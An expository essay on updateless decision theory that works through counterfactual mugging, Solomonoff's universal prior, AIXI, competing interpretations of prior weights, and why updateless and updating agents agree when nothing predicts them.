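# Universal and simplicity priors for updateless policy choice

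## Updateless choice and the universal prior: the two ideas

Decision theory studies how an agent should act when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. It then takes the action with the highest expected value under the revised probabilities. In updateless decision theory, the agent ranks policies using its unrevised prior. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of actions and observations the agent might encounter. The agent follows the highest-ranked policy whatever it observes.

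The choice of prior therefore matters a good deal, since nothing later replaces it. One candidate is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It gives some weight to every hypothesis that can be written as a computer program, and more weight to those with shorter programs. It comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Solomonoff meant the prior for forecasters who learn from each new observation, which leaves open whether it also suits an agent that never revises it.

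### Counterfactual mugging

The usual introduction to updateless choice is a story from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being who can predict what people would do, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, and Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. Had it landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have handed over the 100 dollars on tails.

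Before the toss, a policy of paying on tails has the expected value

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times(-100)+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950,$$

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. This is the ex ante value, the value of a policy under the prior before any observation. After the agent sees tails, paying is worth minus 100 and refusing is still worth zero. The payoffs are the same in both calculations. Only the probability of heads has moved, from one half to zero.

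Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay. The agent had not heard of the game before the coin landed, so it could not have signed a contract binding itself to pay. It will never meet Omega again, so a reputation for paying is useless. A postscript makes the coin deterministic, so a believer in many-worlds quantum mechanics cannot justify paying by pointing to a large share of branches where the money arrives.

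An agent that follows causal decision theory, choosing actions by their effects, refuses to pay. So does one that follows evidential decision theory, choosing actions by what they are evidence for. Yet either agent would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked it beforehand, as the reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces the idea of judging an act by whether one would have wanted to commit to it earlier back to work by the philosophers David Gauthier in 1989 and Christopher Meacham in 2010.

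The readers who argued in the comments on Nesov's post mostly agreed on the arithmetic. One held that anyone who wants to be the kind of person who pays on tails should pay when the coin lands tails. Another answered that the coin has already landed, so the even chance of 10,000 dollars no longer exists. They disagreed about whether to use the probabilities from before or after the toss, and further calculation with the same numbers can't settle that.

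*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) turned the "before" answer into a procedure. The post came out five months after Nesov's and, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, did not yet use the name "updateless". Dai treats possible worlds as programs, some of which call the agent's own decision algorithm, S, as a subroutine. The weights on the programs stay fixed. When S receives an input, it computes how each possible output would change the way the programs run, and returns the output with the best weighted result. Programs that neither call S with that input nor otherwise depend on its answer add the same amount to every option, so S can ignore them without setting their probability to zero.

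Counterfactual mugging can then be written in a few lines of code. The sides of the coin here follow Nesov's story (Dai swaps them). The agent starts with 100 dollars. On tails, the program calls S and subtracts 100 if S pays. On heads, it calls Omega's prediction of S and adds 10,000 if Omega predicts payment. An S that pays ends with either 0 or 10,100, an average of 5,050. An S that refuses ends with 100 both ways. The gap is again 4,950, and it stays 4,950 when S receives the input "tails", because the prediction in the heads branch still depends on what S does with that input. Omega need not be perfect. With these sums, paying is better on average if it makes a prediction of payment more likely by over one percentage point.

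An updateless agent still uses evidence, because its policy takes observations as inputs. In another of Dai's examples, the agent watches someone draw balls from an urn of five red and five white, and before each draw it states the probability of red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came out. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. A Bayesian who updates on each draw would give the same answer.

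McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, drawing on a follow-up post by Dai, gives the general rule. Let $f$ be a mapping from inputs to outputs, $E$ a complete history of the world, $U(E)$ its utility, and $P(f,E)$ the probability of that history if the agent implements $f$. The agent computes

$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} P(f,E)\,U(E)$$

for every $f$, before any input arrives, and keeps the best mapping, $f^*$. On input $X$ it returns $f^*(X)$. It never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

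In Nesov's story, $P$ comes from the fair coin. Abram Demski (2024) observes in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that people who apply a decision theory to a puzzle generally assume that the agent's prior matches the probabilities in the puzzle. A comment under Nesov's post shows how much this assumption matters. It introduces No-mega, who is as trustworthy as Omega, asks for nothing, and pays 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the prior gives probability $p$ to meeting No-mega and $1-p$ to meeting Omega. Paying Omega is then worth $4{,}950(1-p)$ and refusing is worth $10{,}000p$, so paying is better only if $p$ is below about 0.33. An ordinary Bayesian that has met Omega can ignore No-mega, but an updateless agent still gives No-mega its full prior probability, so it needs a value for $p$ that doesn't depend on which one it met.

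### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's approach offers one way to get such numbers, which is to count the bits it takes to describe each possibility. Fix a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can imitate any other. This is the reference machine, in effect the programming language, and the weights depend on which one is chosen. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $s$ is the length of the shortest program $p$ that makes $U$ print it:

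$$K(s)=\min_{p}\{\ell(p): U(p)=s\},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

Now feed the machine random bits, one fair coin toss at a time. Any particular program of $\ell$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Solomonoff's $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with the string $x$:

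$$M(x)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$, and the sum runs over minimal programs, which no longer print $x$ if one cuts bits off the end. A ten-bit program adds 1/1,024 to the total, and an eleven-bit program adds half as much. Short programs dominate the sum, and $M(x)$ is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$, an approximation that *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (2007) uses.

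$M$ is a semimeasure, not quite a probability distribution, because the weights of the two continuations, $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$, add up to less than $M(x)$. The shortfall arises because some programs print $x$ and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. Marcus Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, corrects the shortfall by rescaling the two continuations at every step so that they sum to one.

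The property that earns $M$ the word "universal" is domination. For every computable probability distribution $\mu$ over sequences there is a constant $c$ such that, for all strings $x$,

$$M(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-K(\mu)-c}\,\mu(x),$$

where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$. The proof idea is short, and Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, set it out for machines. Take a machine $T$ that produces data with the probabilities $\mu$ when it runs on coin tosses. The universal machine can imitate $T$ once it has read a fixed prefix $q$. So whenever some bits make $T$ print $x$, the same bits with $q$ in front make $U$ print $x$, and coin tosses produce $q$ with probability $2^{-\ell(q)}$. $M$ can therefore fall short of $\mu$ by that factor at most. The factor does not depend on $x$, so it does not get worse as the data pile up.

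Solomonoff used domination in 1978 to bound the total error of a forecaster who starts from $M$. For binary sequences drawn from a computable $\mu$, and with $M$ rescaled as above, Hutter writes the bound in a form equivalent to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\ <\ \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu),$$

leaving aside a constant that depends on the reference machine. The string $x_{<t}$ is everything seen before step $t$. The bracket holds the gap between the forecaster's probability for the next bit and the true one, squared. Domination caps the total relative entropy between the two forecasts, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, at $K(\mu)\ln 2$. The squared gap at each step is never more than half the relative entropy at that step.

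The sum is finite even though it covers infinitely many forecasts. If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the sum is below about 347. Each forecast that misses the true probability by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such misses is fewer than 35,000. Hutter shows that the expected number of wrong predictions is also finite when a program completely determines the sequence.

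The bound does not restrict when the errors occur, so they could come late. It also holds only in expectation, so the forecasts may still be poor after an unlucky run of data. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds* starts from this limitation. The bound also applies to a forecaster who conditions on everything seen so far.

### From predicting to acting

An agent also changes what it sees. The usual framework comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, and Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, give a compact version. At each step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history before step $t$ is $h_{<t}=a_1e_1\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. A deterministic policy $\pi$ turns histories into actions:

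$$a_t=\pi(h_{<t}).$$

An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the latest action. Over several steps these probabilities multiply:

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\nu(e_i\mid h_{<i}a_i).$$

The double bar marks the actions as inputs, which the agent supplies and to which the environment assigns no probability. The value of a policy in an environment is the reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

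$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1}r_t\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the $1-\gamma$ in front keeps the value in the same range.

The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it averages over a class $\mathcal{M}$ of them. The result is the universal mixture, the counterpart of Solomonoff's $M$ for agents that act:

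$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),\qquad w(\nu)\propto 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) defines the class as every environment whose probabilities an algorithm can approach from below. This includes all computable environments and some semimeasures, which are environments that may stop producing percepts. Because the class is so large, Leike and Hutter regard the assumption that it contains the true environment as rather weak.

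AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, is the policy that does best in this mixture:

$$\pi^*_\xi=\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\xi},\qquad\text{where at the start}\quad V^{\pi}_{\xi}=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

AIXI is still the standard theoretical ideal in this field. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as the upper limit of a formal measure of machine intelligence and notes that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

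In this form, AIXI already looks updateless, because it ranks whole policies by their weighted value before the first observation, much as McAllister's rule does. But an environment in this framework responds only to the actions the agent has taken so far, whereas Omega's response on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails. The formula for $\nu$ does not directly represent such a dependence.

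An updateless agent still needs a prior. Demski imagines that people have found the correct utility function and know how to build an updateless agent around it, but still have to choose its prior, and asks, "Would you give it a broad prior, like Solomonoff's prior?" The sceptical interlocutor in the essay says no, and would give the agent our own prior. A broader one would sacrifice utility to worlds we do not believe in, and a better-informed one might pass up bargains we would have endorsed. Solomonoff's bound does not settle whether the prior weights should be $2^{-K(\nu)}$, because it limits the error of forecasts that learn from data, while an updateless agent ranks its policies by the weights it had before seeing any data.

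## The case for evaluating policies under a universal prior

The idea of giving an updateless agent a universal prior grew out of online discussions in 2009 and 2010, and the people who developed it never fully agreed that the prior belonged in the theory. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* does not name Solomonoff's prior. In the theory's most general form, the agent's algorithm S has a utility function over everything that happens in all the world programs together. Dai points out that the agent's preferences about one program often do not depend on what happens in another, and that a probability distribution over the programs, with a separate utility function for each, can then represent those preferences equally well. The probabilities therefore begin as a way to represent the agent's preferences.

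Dai suggests a very large default list, the physicist Max Tegmark's "Level IV multiverse", in which every mathematical structure exists physically. Dai argues that we cannot rule out such a multiverse, and that we might care about mathematical structures even if they do not exist physically. Dai does not specify in the post how much weight each structure should get.

The pseudonymous writer cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, filled that gap. (UDT is short for updateless decision theory.) According to the post, the most general choice of weights then available was the Solomonoff prior. Combined with McAllister's rule of optimising over whole mappings, this gives

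$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{p}2^{-\ell(p)}\,U\big(E_p^{\pi}\big),$$

where $p$ runs over programs for whole worlds and $E_p^{\pi}$ is the history that $p$ produces if the agent's policy is $\pi$. Unlike the environments in AIXI's mixture, a world program can consult $\pi$ anywhere, including inside a predictor's calculations. If $U$ is the reward the agent receives in that history, the rule becomes an updateless version of AIXI. That version has remained a sketch, partly because one world may contain several copies of the agent that receive different rewards.

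Nesov objected in the comments that computable worlds and a universal prior are wrong for most preferences, including human ones. Elsewhere in the comments, cousin_it said that updateless choice works with any prior, and that Solomonoff's prior could not be the final answer because it depends on a choice of programming language. The universal prior therefore needs its own justification, separate from the argument for updateless choice.

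### No computable world left out

If an updateless agent's prior gives a world zero weight, the agent cannot repair the omission later. Nothing that happens in that world affects the score of any policy, so every action ranks equally in situations that arise only there. A universal prior avoids this problem for all computable worlds because it gives each of them nonzero weight, whichever reference machine defines it.

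Any other prior that gives every program some positive weight does the same. The size of the weight also matters, because evidence will never raise it. A tiny weight does no harm when an action affects only the world in which the agent takes it. But suppose a predictor in world A rewards the agent for something it would do in world B, where doing it causes a loss. If B takes 20 more bits to describe than A, the loss in B has to be about a million times the reward in A before the agent refuses. It will accept any smaller loss, even when all its evidence indicates that it is in B.

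The prior also leaves out worlds that no program can compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was developing a related decision theory at the time, answered this complaint in a mailing-list thread, *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009). He wrote that the universal distribution is meant to beat any computable probability distribution over the universe, and that it does not assume the universe itself is computable.

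This is a good answer for a forecaster, and the domination property supports it. cousin_it came to accept it but was unsure how it fitted with updateless choice, and Nesov asked why better predictions should be interesting if the universe is not computable. The worry is serious because the updateless formula adds up utility across the programs, so each program counts as a place where things go well or badly. A program might predict an uncomputable world very closely without containing anything the agent values in that world.

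### Occam's razor

A universal prior also quantifies the old advice to prefer simple hypotheses. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* tries to derive this preference from the assumption that something computes our world. Since we don't know what, suppose that a universal machine runs a program made of random bits, as in the definition of $M$. Drawing such a program amounts to drawing a universe, with a strong bias towards those with short descriptions, and then drawing a history from it.

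The derivation still needs the random bits to be uniform. Without that assumption, we get only the much weaker result that sufficiently long programs must all have very low probabilities. This holds because at most 1,000 programs can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, and a similar limit applies at any other threshold. But a prior could satisfy this result and still favour million-bit programs over ten-bit ones, as long as the probabilities eventually fell.

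An example from cousin_it shows how the stronger preference affects an agent's choices. Pressing a button will hurt a person in a sealed box, unless the laws of physics make a local exception that saves them. No outside observation can distinguish the two theories. If the exception takes 20 extra bits to write down, the world with it has about a millionth of the weight of the world without it, so the agent does not press the button. In the comments, cousin_it applied the same reasoning to quantum mechanics. If a choice has different moral consequences under the many-worlds and Copenhagen interpretations, an agent with a simplicity prior should act as if many-worlds were true.

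The number of bits needed to specify the exception depends on the reference machine, and on some machines it is small. Forecasters' standard reply is that changing the machine changes the number of prediction errors only by a constant, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains. This doesn't help with the sealed box, where both theories predict the same observations and the decision depends entirely on the prior weights.

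### Ignorance of the agent's own branch

Updateless agents pay in counterfactual mugging because their prior still gives weight to heads. Suppose the people who write the prior have already seen good evidence of tails and set its probability at 0.995. A policy of paying is then worth

$$0.995\times(-100)+0.005\times 10{,}000=-49.5,$$

and the agent refuses. It has not updated on anything, but its designers have, and the prior contains what they learned. The agent pays only if the prior probability of tails is below about 0.990.

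The formula for a universal prior does not refer to what has happened in our world, which should keep such trades available. Programs for the heads and tails worlds can be almost identical, so it seems natural to give them the same weight. A commenter on cousin_it's post observed that nobody has computed those weights. People treat them as equal because they see no reason why one side should be simpler.

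Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) questions whether any prior can represent total ignorance, as a distribution that comes before all observation ought to. Anyone who examines a universal distribution can work out which universal machine defines it, and Dai asks where that information came from. If evolution gave us a prior with useful information in it, Dai replies, then evolution would be acting roughly like a Bayesian learner, and what we inherit would be its posterior. The prior it started from would still have to represent ignorance.

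A small difference in description length can be enough to prevent a trade. If the reference machine happens to make the tails world seven bits shorter to describe than the heads world, the odds are 128 to 1 in favor of tails and the agent refuses to pay. If the difference is six bits, the odds are 64 to 1 and the agent pays.

An ideal agent with a universal prior works out exactly what every program does, so changing the universal machine does not remove its mathematical knowledge. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a "counterlogical" mugging, in which Omega uses a digit of a mathematical constant instead of a coin. No program makes the digit come out differently, so the agent collects the prize in none of the worlds it considers. To have a reason to accept such a trade, it would need some form of uncertainty about mathematics. Dai's original design allows for this with a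 "mathematical intuition" that estimates how programs will run, but the universal prior does not supply it.

### A common basis for coordination

Two updateless agents with different priors may commit to policies that work badly together, and since neither revises its prior, later experience need not bring them closer. If they share a prior, each can reproduce the calculation behind the other's choice. Dai's framework uses this, because the agent's program, S, takes into account any program that always gives the same output as S. When two copies of an agent face the same choice, each can treat its decision as determining both choices.

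This argument, unlike the other three, requires the agents to use the same reference machine. Forecasters who start from different machines will come to make similar predictions as they watch the same data, but two updateless agents can keep weighting a pair of worlds differently forever. Each may have a universal prior and still judge the other's policy to be poor. To benefit from a common standpoint, they would first have to agree on a machine, and the mathematics of universal priors does not determine which one.

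Even a common prior leaves some conflicts unsettled. One of the open problems that cousin_it listed in 2010 is a game in which two players each write down a demand. If the demands add up to more than 10 dollars, both players get nothing, and otherwise each gets what they asked for. Two superintelligences could presumably settle on 5 dollars each, but a human playing against a superintelligence can demand 9, knowing that the opponent will predict this and settle for 1. The human gains by being the player whose demand the other takes as given, and the prior doesn't determine which player that is. Dai still counted the problem as open in a comment 13 years later.

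### Belief or care

So far the weights have been numbers in a formula. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* sets out four accounts of what they could mean:

- Only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
- Worlds differ in how real they are, and the weights measure this.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each.

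Dai finds something arbitrary in each of these accounts. If a single world is real, we have no information about the process that selected it. If all of them are real, we cannot weight them equally, because equal weights on infinitely many separate worlds cannot add up to one. Dai leans towards the caring account because arbitrariness is least objectionable there, as people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

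An agent's choices cannot reveal which account is right. Let $w_i$ be the weight on world $i$ and $U_i(\pi)$ the utility of policy $\pi$ there. For any positive numbers $c_i$,

$$\sum_i w_i\,U_i(\pi)=\sum_i (c_i w_i)\,\frac{U_i(\pi)}{c_i}.$$

Halving the weight on a world and doubling all the utilities in it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. So if the products of weight and utility are the same, the same policy is best whether the weights represent what the agent believes or how much it cares about each world. The two readings differ in why the agent should follow that policy.

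Counterfactual mugging illustrates the difference. If only one world is real and the coin landed tails, nobody receives the 10,000 dollars, and the agent pays because the policy was a good one to adopt beforehand. On the caring reading, the heads world also exists, and someone there gets the money. The agent has no reason to stop caring about that person when it learns that it is in the tails world, so updateless choice looks much less strange.

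However, if probabilities are only degrees of care, it is unclear what ordinary certainty is. A commenter on Dai's post imagined an altruist who sees a coin land tails but still cares about the worlds where it landed heads. Surely this person is now almost certain that the coin landed tails in their own world. The commenter suggested that a probability also reflects how much one's actions can influence a world.

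### Whether a prior can be mistaken

If the weights are beliefs about which world is real, they can be badly wrong. A prior might give the real world a weight of $2^{-1000}$ and a fictitious world a weight a thousand times larger. The agent's policy could then accept losses in the real world for gains in one that doesn't exist. If the weights instead measure how real each world is, they could also be wrong, but it is hard to see what observation would reveal the error.

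On the caring reading, the weights express how much you care about each world, so no fact can make them wrong. Another commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* raised the awkward question of why we shouldn't then adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, which puts all the weight on worlds where everything turns out well. One reply was that people don't actually care about those worlds alone, just as they don't rewrite their utility functions to make every outcome infinitely good. As a test, the person replying asked whether you would put all your money into lottery tickets if someone gave you a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real. If you wouldn't, perhaps you already care more about simple worlds.

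The test makes wishful thinking look unattractive, but it falls well short of supporting weights of $2^{-K}$. Someone might decline the lottery tickets without halving their concern for a world for each extra bit in its description. On this reading, the Occam argument becomes a claim about the agent's values, and two agents with different reference machines want different things. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists the origin of such preferences among the theory's unsolved problems.

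Demski complains in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that people begin with a subjective prior, which only describes an agent's uncertainty, and end up treating it as a fact about how often each kind of world occurs in a multiverse of all computations. Demski calls this replacing Bayesian subjectivism with "multiverse frequentism". The switch makes a sacrifice for a distant possibility look like a fair exchange with people who really exist, though the prior is the only evidence of how many such people there are.

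The essay's imaginary critic answers that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior, which is the best description of reality it has. Demski replies that Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing them in detail, and can think the same of her own future beliefs. Suppose designers have narrowed the human prior to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe, and their AI could find out which is right. Even the critic wants the AI to learn the answer and act on it instead of keeping a 50–50 mixture forever.

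Demski concludes that we need some notion of a correct prior, but grants that correctness here may be partly subjective, as it might be in ethics. A comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes two ways an agent could revise its prior without conditioning on ordinary observations. It might become aware of possibilities it had overlooked, or it might reflect on the principles for setting priors and change its mind about them. A universal prior already covers every computable world, so only the second kind of revision could change how it treats those worlds. Such reflection might lead the agent to change its simplicity weights or drop them.

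## Why updateless and updating agents agree when nothing predicts them

In many decision problems, the world responds only to the actions an agent takes. There, an agent that follows the policy with the highest ex ante value acts the same way as a Bayesian who starts with the same prior and updates it. Economists call this agreement dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent still wants to carry out its original plan after the information arrives. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) cites a 2002 result by Paolo Ghirardato that, under the standard axioms of expected utility, Bayes' rule is the only way of updating with this property.

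### Two worlds and a signal

Suppose an agent is in either world A, with prior probability 0.6, or world B, with prior probability 0.4. Before it acts, a signal appears with probability 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B. The agent then chooses between action x, which is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, and action y, which is worth 1 in B and 0 in A. It has four possible policies.

| After the signal | Without the signal | Value in A | Value in B | Ex ante value |
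|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| x | x | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| y | y | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| y | x | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

The last column is 0.6 times the value in A plus 0.4 times the value in B. An updateless agent adopts the policy in the top row before anything happens.

An updating agent chooses after observing whether the signal appears. The joint probability of the signal and A is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and that of the signal and B is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If the agent sees the signal, the probability of A rises to 0.54/0.62, or about 0.871, and it chooses x. The joint probabilities of no signal with A and with B are 0.06 and 0.32, so if the agent sees no signal, the probability of A falls to 0.06/0.38, or about 0.158, and it chooses y. The agent therefore follows the policy in the top row.

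Choosing x after the signal adds 0.54 to the ex ante value, and choosing y adds 0.08. The updateless agent compares these numbers directly. The updating agent first divides both by 0.62, the probability of seeing the signal, but this doesn't change which one is larger, so both agents choose x.

A bad prior therefore misleads both agents in the same way. If the prior probability of A were 0.95, then without the signal, x would be worth 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 and y only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. Both agents would choose x whatever they saw.

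### The general argument

The same reasoning works for any number of steps and any mixture of environments. Start by writing the ex ante value as a sum over histories:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\sum_{e_{1:k}}\gamma^{k-1}\,r_k\;\xi(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k}),\qquad a_i=\pi(h_{<i}).$$

Each history of $k$ steps adds to the value its latest reward, discounted and multiplied by the history's probability. An environment that stops producing percepts adds nothing further. Leike and Hutter call this sum the recursive value, to distinguish it from an older, iterative definition.

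Now choose one history $h=h_{<t}$ that the agent might reach under $\pi$, and separate the histories that continue $h$ from all the others. The probability of any history that continues $h$ is a product of two factors, the probability of reaching $h$ and the probability of the rest given $h$:

$$\xi(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k})=\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})\;\xi(e_{t:k}\mid h,\,a_{t:k}).$$

The first factor is the same for all of these histories, so it can come out of the sum:

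$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}=C_h+\gamma^{t-1}\,\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})\;V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h).$$

$C_h$ collects the terms from all the other histories, and $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ is the value of following $\pi$ from $h$ onwards.

Suppose we change what $\pi$ says to do at $h$ and afterwards. $C_h$ stays the same, because the agent never uses those instructions in the histories that $C_h$ covers. The probability of reaching $h$ also stays the same, because it depends only on the agent's earlier actions. Only $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ can change, and its coefficient is positive, so increasing it increases the policy's ex ante value. A policy with the highest possible ex ante value must therefore have the highest possible value from every history it can reach.

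The updating agent maximises this same $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$. Conditioning the mixture on $h$ changes the weight on each environment according to Bayes' rule:

$$w(\nu\mid h)=\frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}.$$

A policy's value at the start is a weighted average over environments, as Hutter proves in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, and the same is true from $h$ onwards with the posterior weights:

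$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h).$$

An updateless agent with a universal prior therefore benefits from learning here, although it never changes the weights in its prior. An environment that gave a low probability to what the agent has seen has little influence, in the ex ante sum, on what the best policy does next. The agent's choices improve with evidence as AIXI's do, but it shares AIXI's limitations. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it never tries.

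### Planning one step at a time

AIXI can choose its actions without ever listing whole policies. With a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and no discounting, its next action after the history $h_{<t}$ is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_t+\dots+r_m)\,\xi(e_{t:m}\mid h_{<t},\,a_{t:m}).$$

This procedure, called expectimax, first finds the best last action for every possible situation. It then averages over the percepts that could lead there to find the best action before that, and continues back to the present.

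Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, proves that this search chooses the same action as a search over whole policies. The proof depends on exchanging a maximum and a sum. Let $f$ be a rule that gives the next action for each percept $e$, and let $g(e,a)$ be the probability-weighted reward from taking action $a$ after $e$. Then

$$\max_{f}\sum_{e}g\big(e,f(e)\big)=\sum_{e}\max_{a}g(e,a).$$

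The best rule takes the best action for each percept, because choosing an action for one percept doesn't restrict the choices for the others. Hutter writes out the proof for the second action in a three-step lifetime and says that the general case differs only in its messier notation. The proof holds for the universal mixture as well as for a known environment.

The exchange also greatly reduces the computation. With two actions, two possible percepts and five steps, a policy specifies an action for each of 31 percept sequences, so there are $2^{31}$ policies, over two billion. The expectimax tree has only 1,024 complete paths.

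The result also holds for an infinite lifetime, which has no last step to start from. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy that copies AIXI for $k$ steps and then follows the best continuation from there. Each of AIXI's actions begins some best continuation, so every $\pi_k$ has the highest possible ex ante value. A lemma in *Bad Universal Priors* implies that two policies that agree for the first $k$ steps differ in value by at most $\gamma^k$. AIXI's value is therefore within $\gamma^k$ of the optimum for every $k$, so it equals the optimum.

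### Conditions on the world and the prior

The proof treated $C_h$ as fixed while the agent's instructions at $h$ changed. This requires the policy to affect the world only through the actions the agent actually takes. That condition fails if, for example, a predictor in some other history pays the agent for what it would do at $h$. Percepts also must not depend on later actions, a condition the AIXI literature calls "chronological".

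Both agents must also start from the same prior, fixed before they know which decision they will face. The prior can be inaccurate. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) reviews the standard theorem that any dynamically consistent agent of this kind acts like a Bayesian with some belief, possibly false, about how its signals arise.

Without such a prior, updateless and updating agents can choose differently. A minimax agent chooses the policy with the best worst case. In the two-world example, if it chooses its policy before seeing the signal, it can secure an expected payoff of about 0.82 in either world by mostly following the signal and occasionally choosing y regardless. If it applies the minimax rule only after seeing the signal, both worlds are still possible, so it chooses x or y with equal probability and secures only 0.5.

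*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) shows that the plan made in advance corresponds to Bayesian choice under a "least favourable" prior, the prior that makes the problem hardest. This prior depends on the problem. It assigns A a probability of about 0.18 in the example, but would assign A about 0.82 if the signal appeared with probability 0.8 in A and 0.1 in B. With an ordinary Bayesian prior, dynamic consistency holds for every decision problem.

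### Discounting and changes of plan

An agent can also change its plans because it starts to value rewards differently. Many people would rather have 110 dollars in 31 days than 100 dollars in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, they choose 100 dollars today over 110 dollars tomorrow, even though they have learned nothing new about the world.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, work out exactly which ways of discounting avoid such reversals. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. Its plans are consistent in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a constant $\alpha_k$ such that

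$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\qquad\text{for all }t\ge k.$$

Multiplying all the future weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies. But if the ratio between two weights changes, one can construct an environment that offers a choice between rewards at those two times, sized so that the agent's preference reverses.

Geometric discounting, with weights $\gamma^t$, satisfies the condition. So does a fixed lifetime, where the agent counts all rewards equally up to a set date and ignores later ones. A window that moves forward with the agent does not satisfy it, and the step-by-step agent may then fail to carry out the policy it would have chosen at the start. Hutter's original definition of AIXI allows either a fixed lifetime or a moving window.

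In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward grows the longer it waits. It is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that considers only the current step and the next prefers 2/3 at the second step to 1/2 now, so it waits. At the second step it prefers 3/4 to 2/3, so it waits again, and it continues this way forever and gets nothing. An updateless agent that considers only the first two steps would commit at the start to collecting 2/3 at the second step. With geometric discounting and $\gamma=0.9$, both agents collect at the third step.

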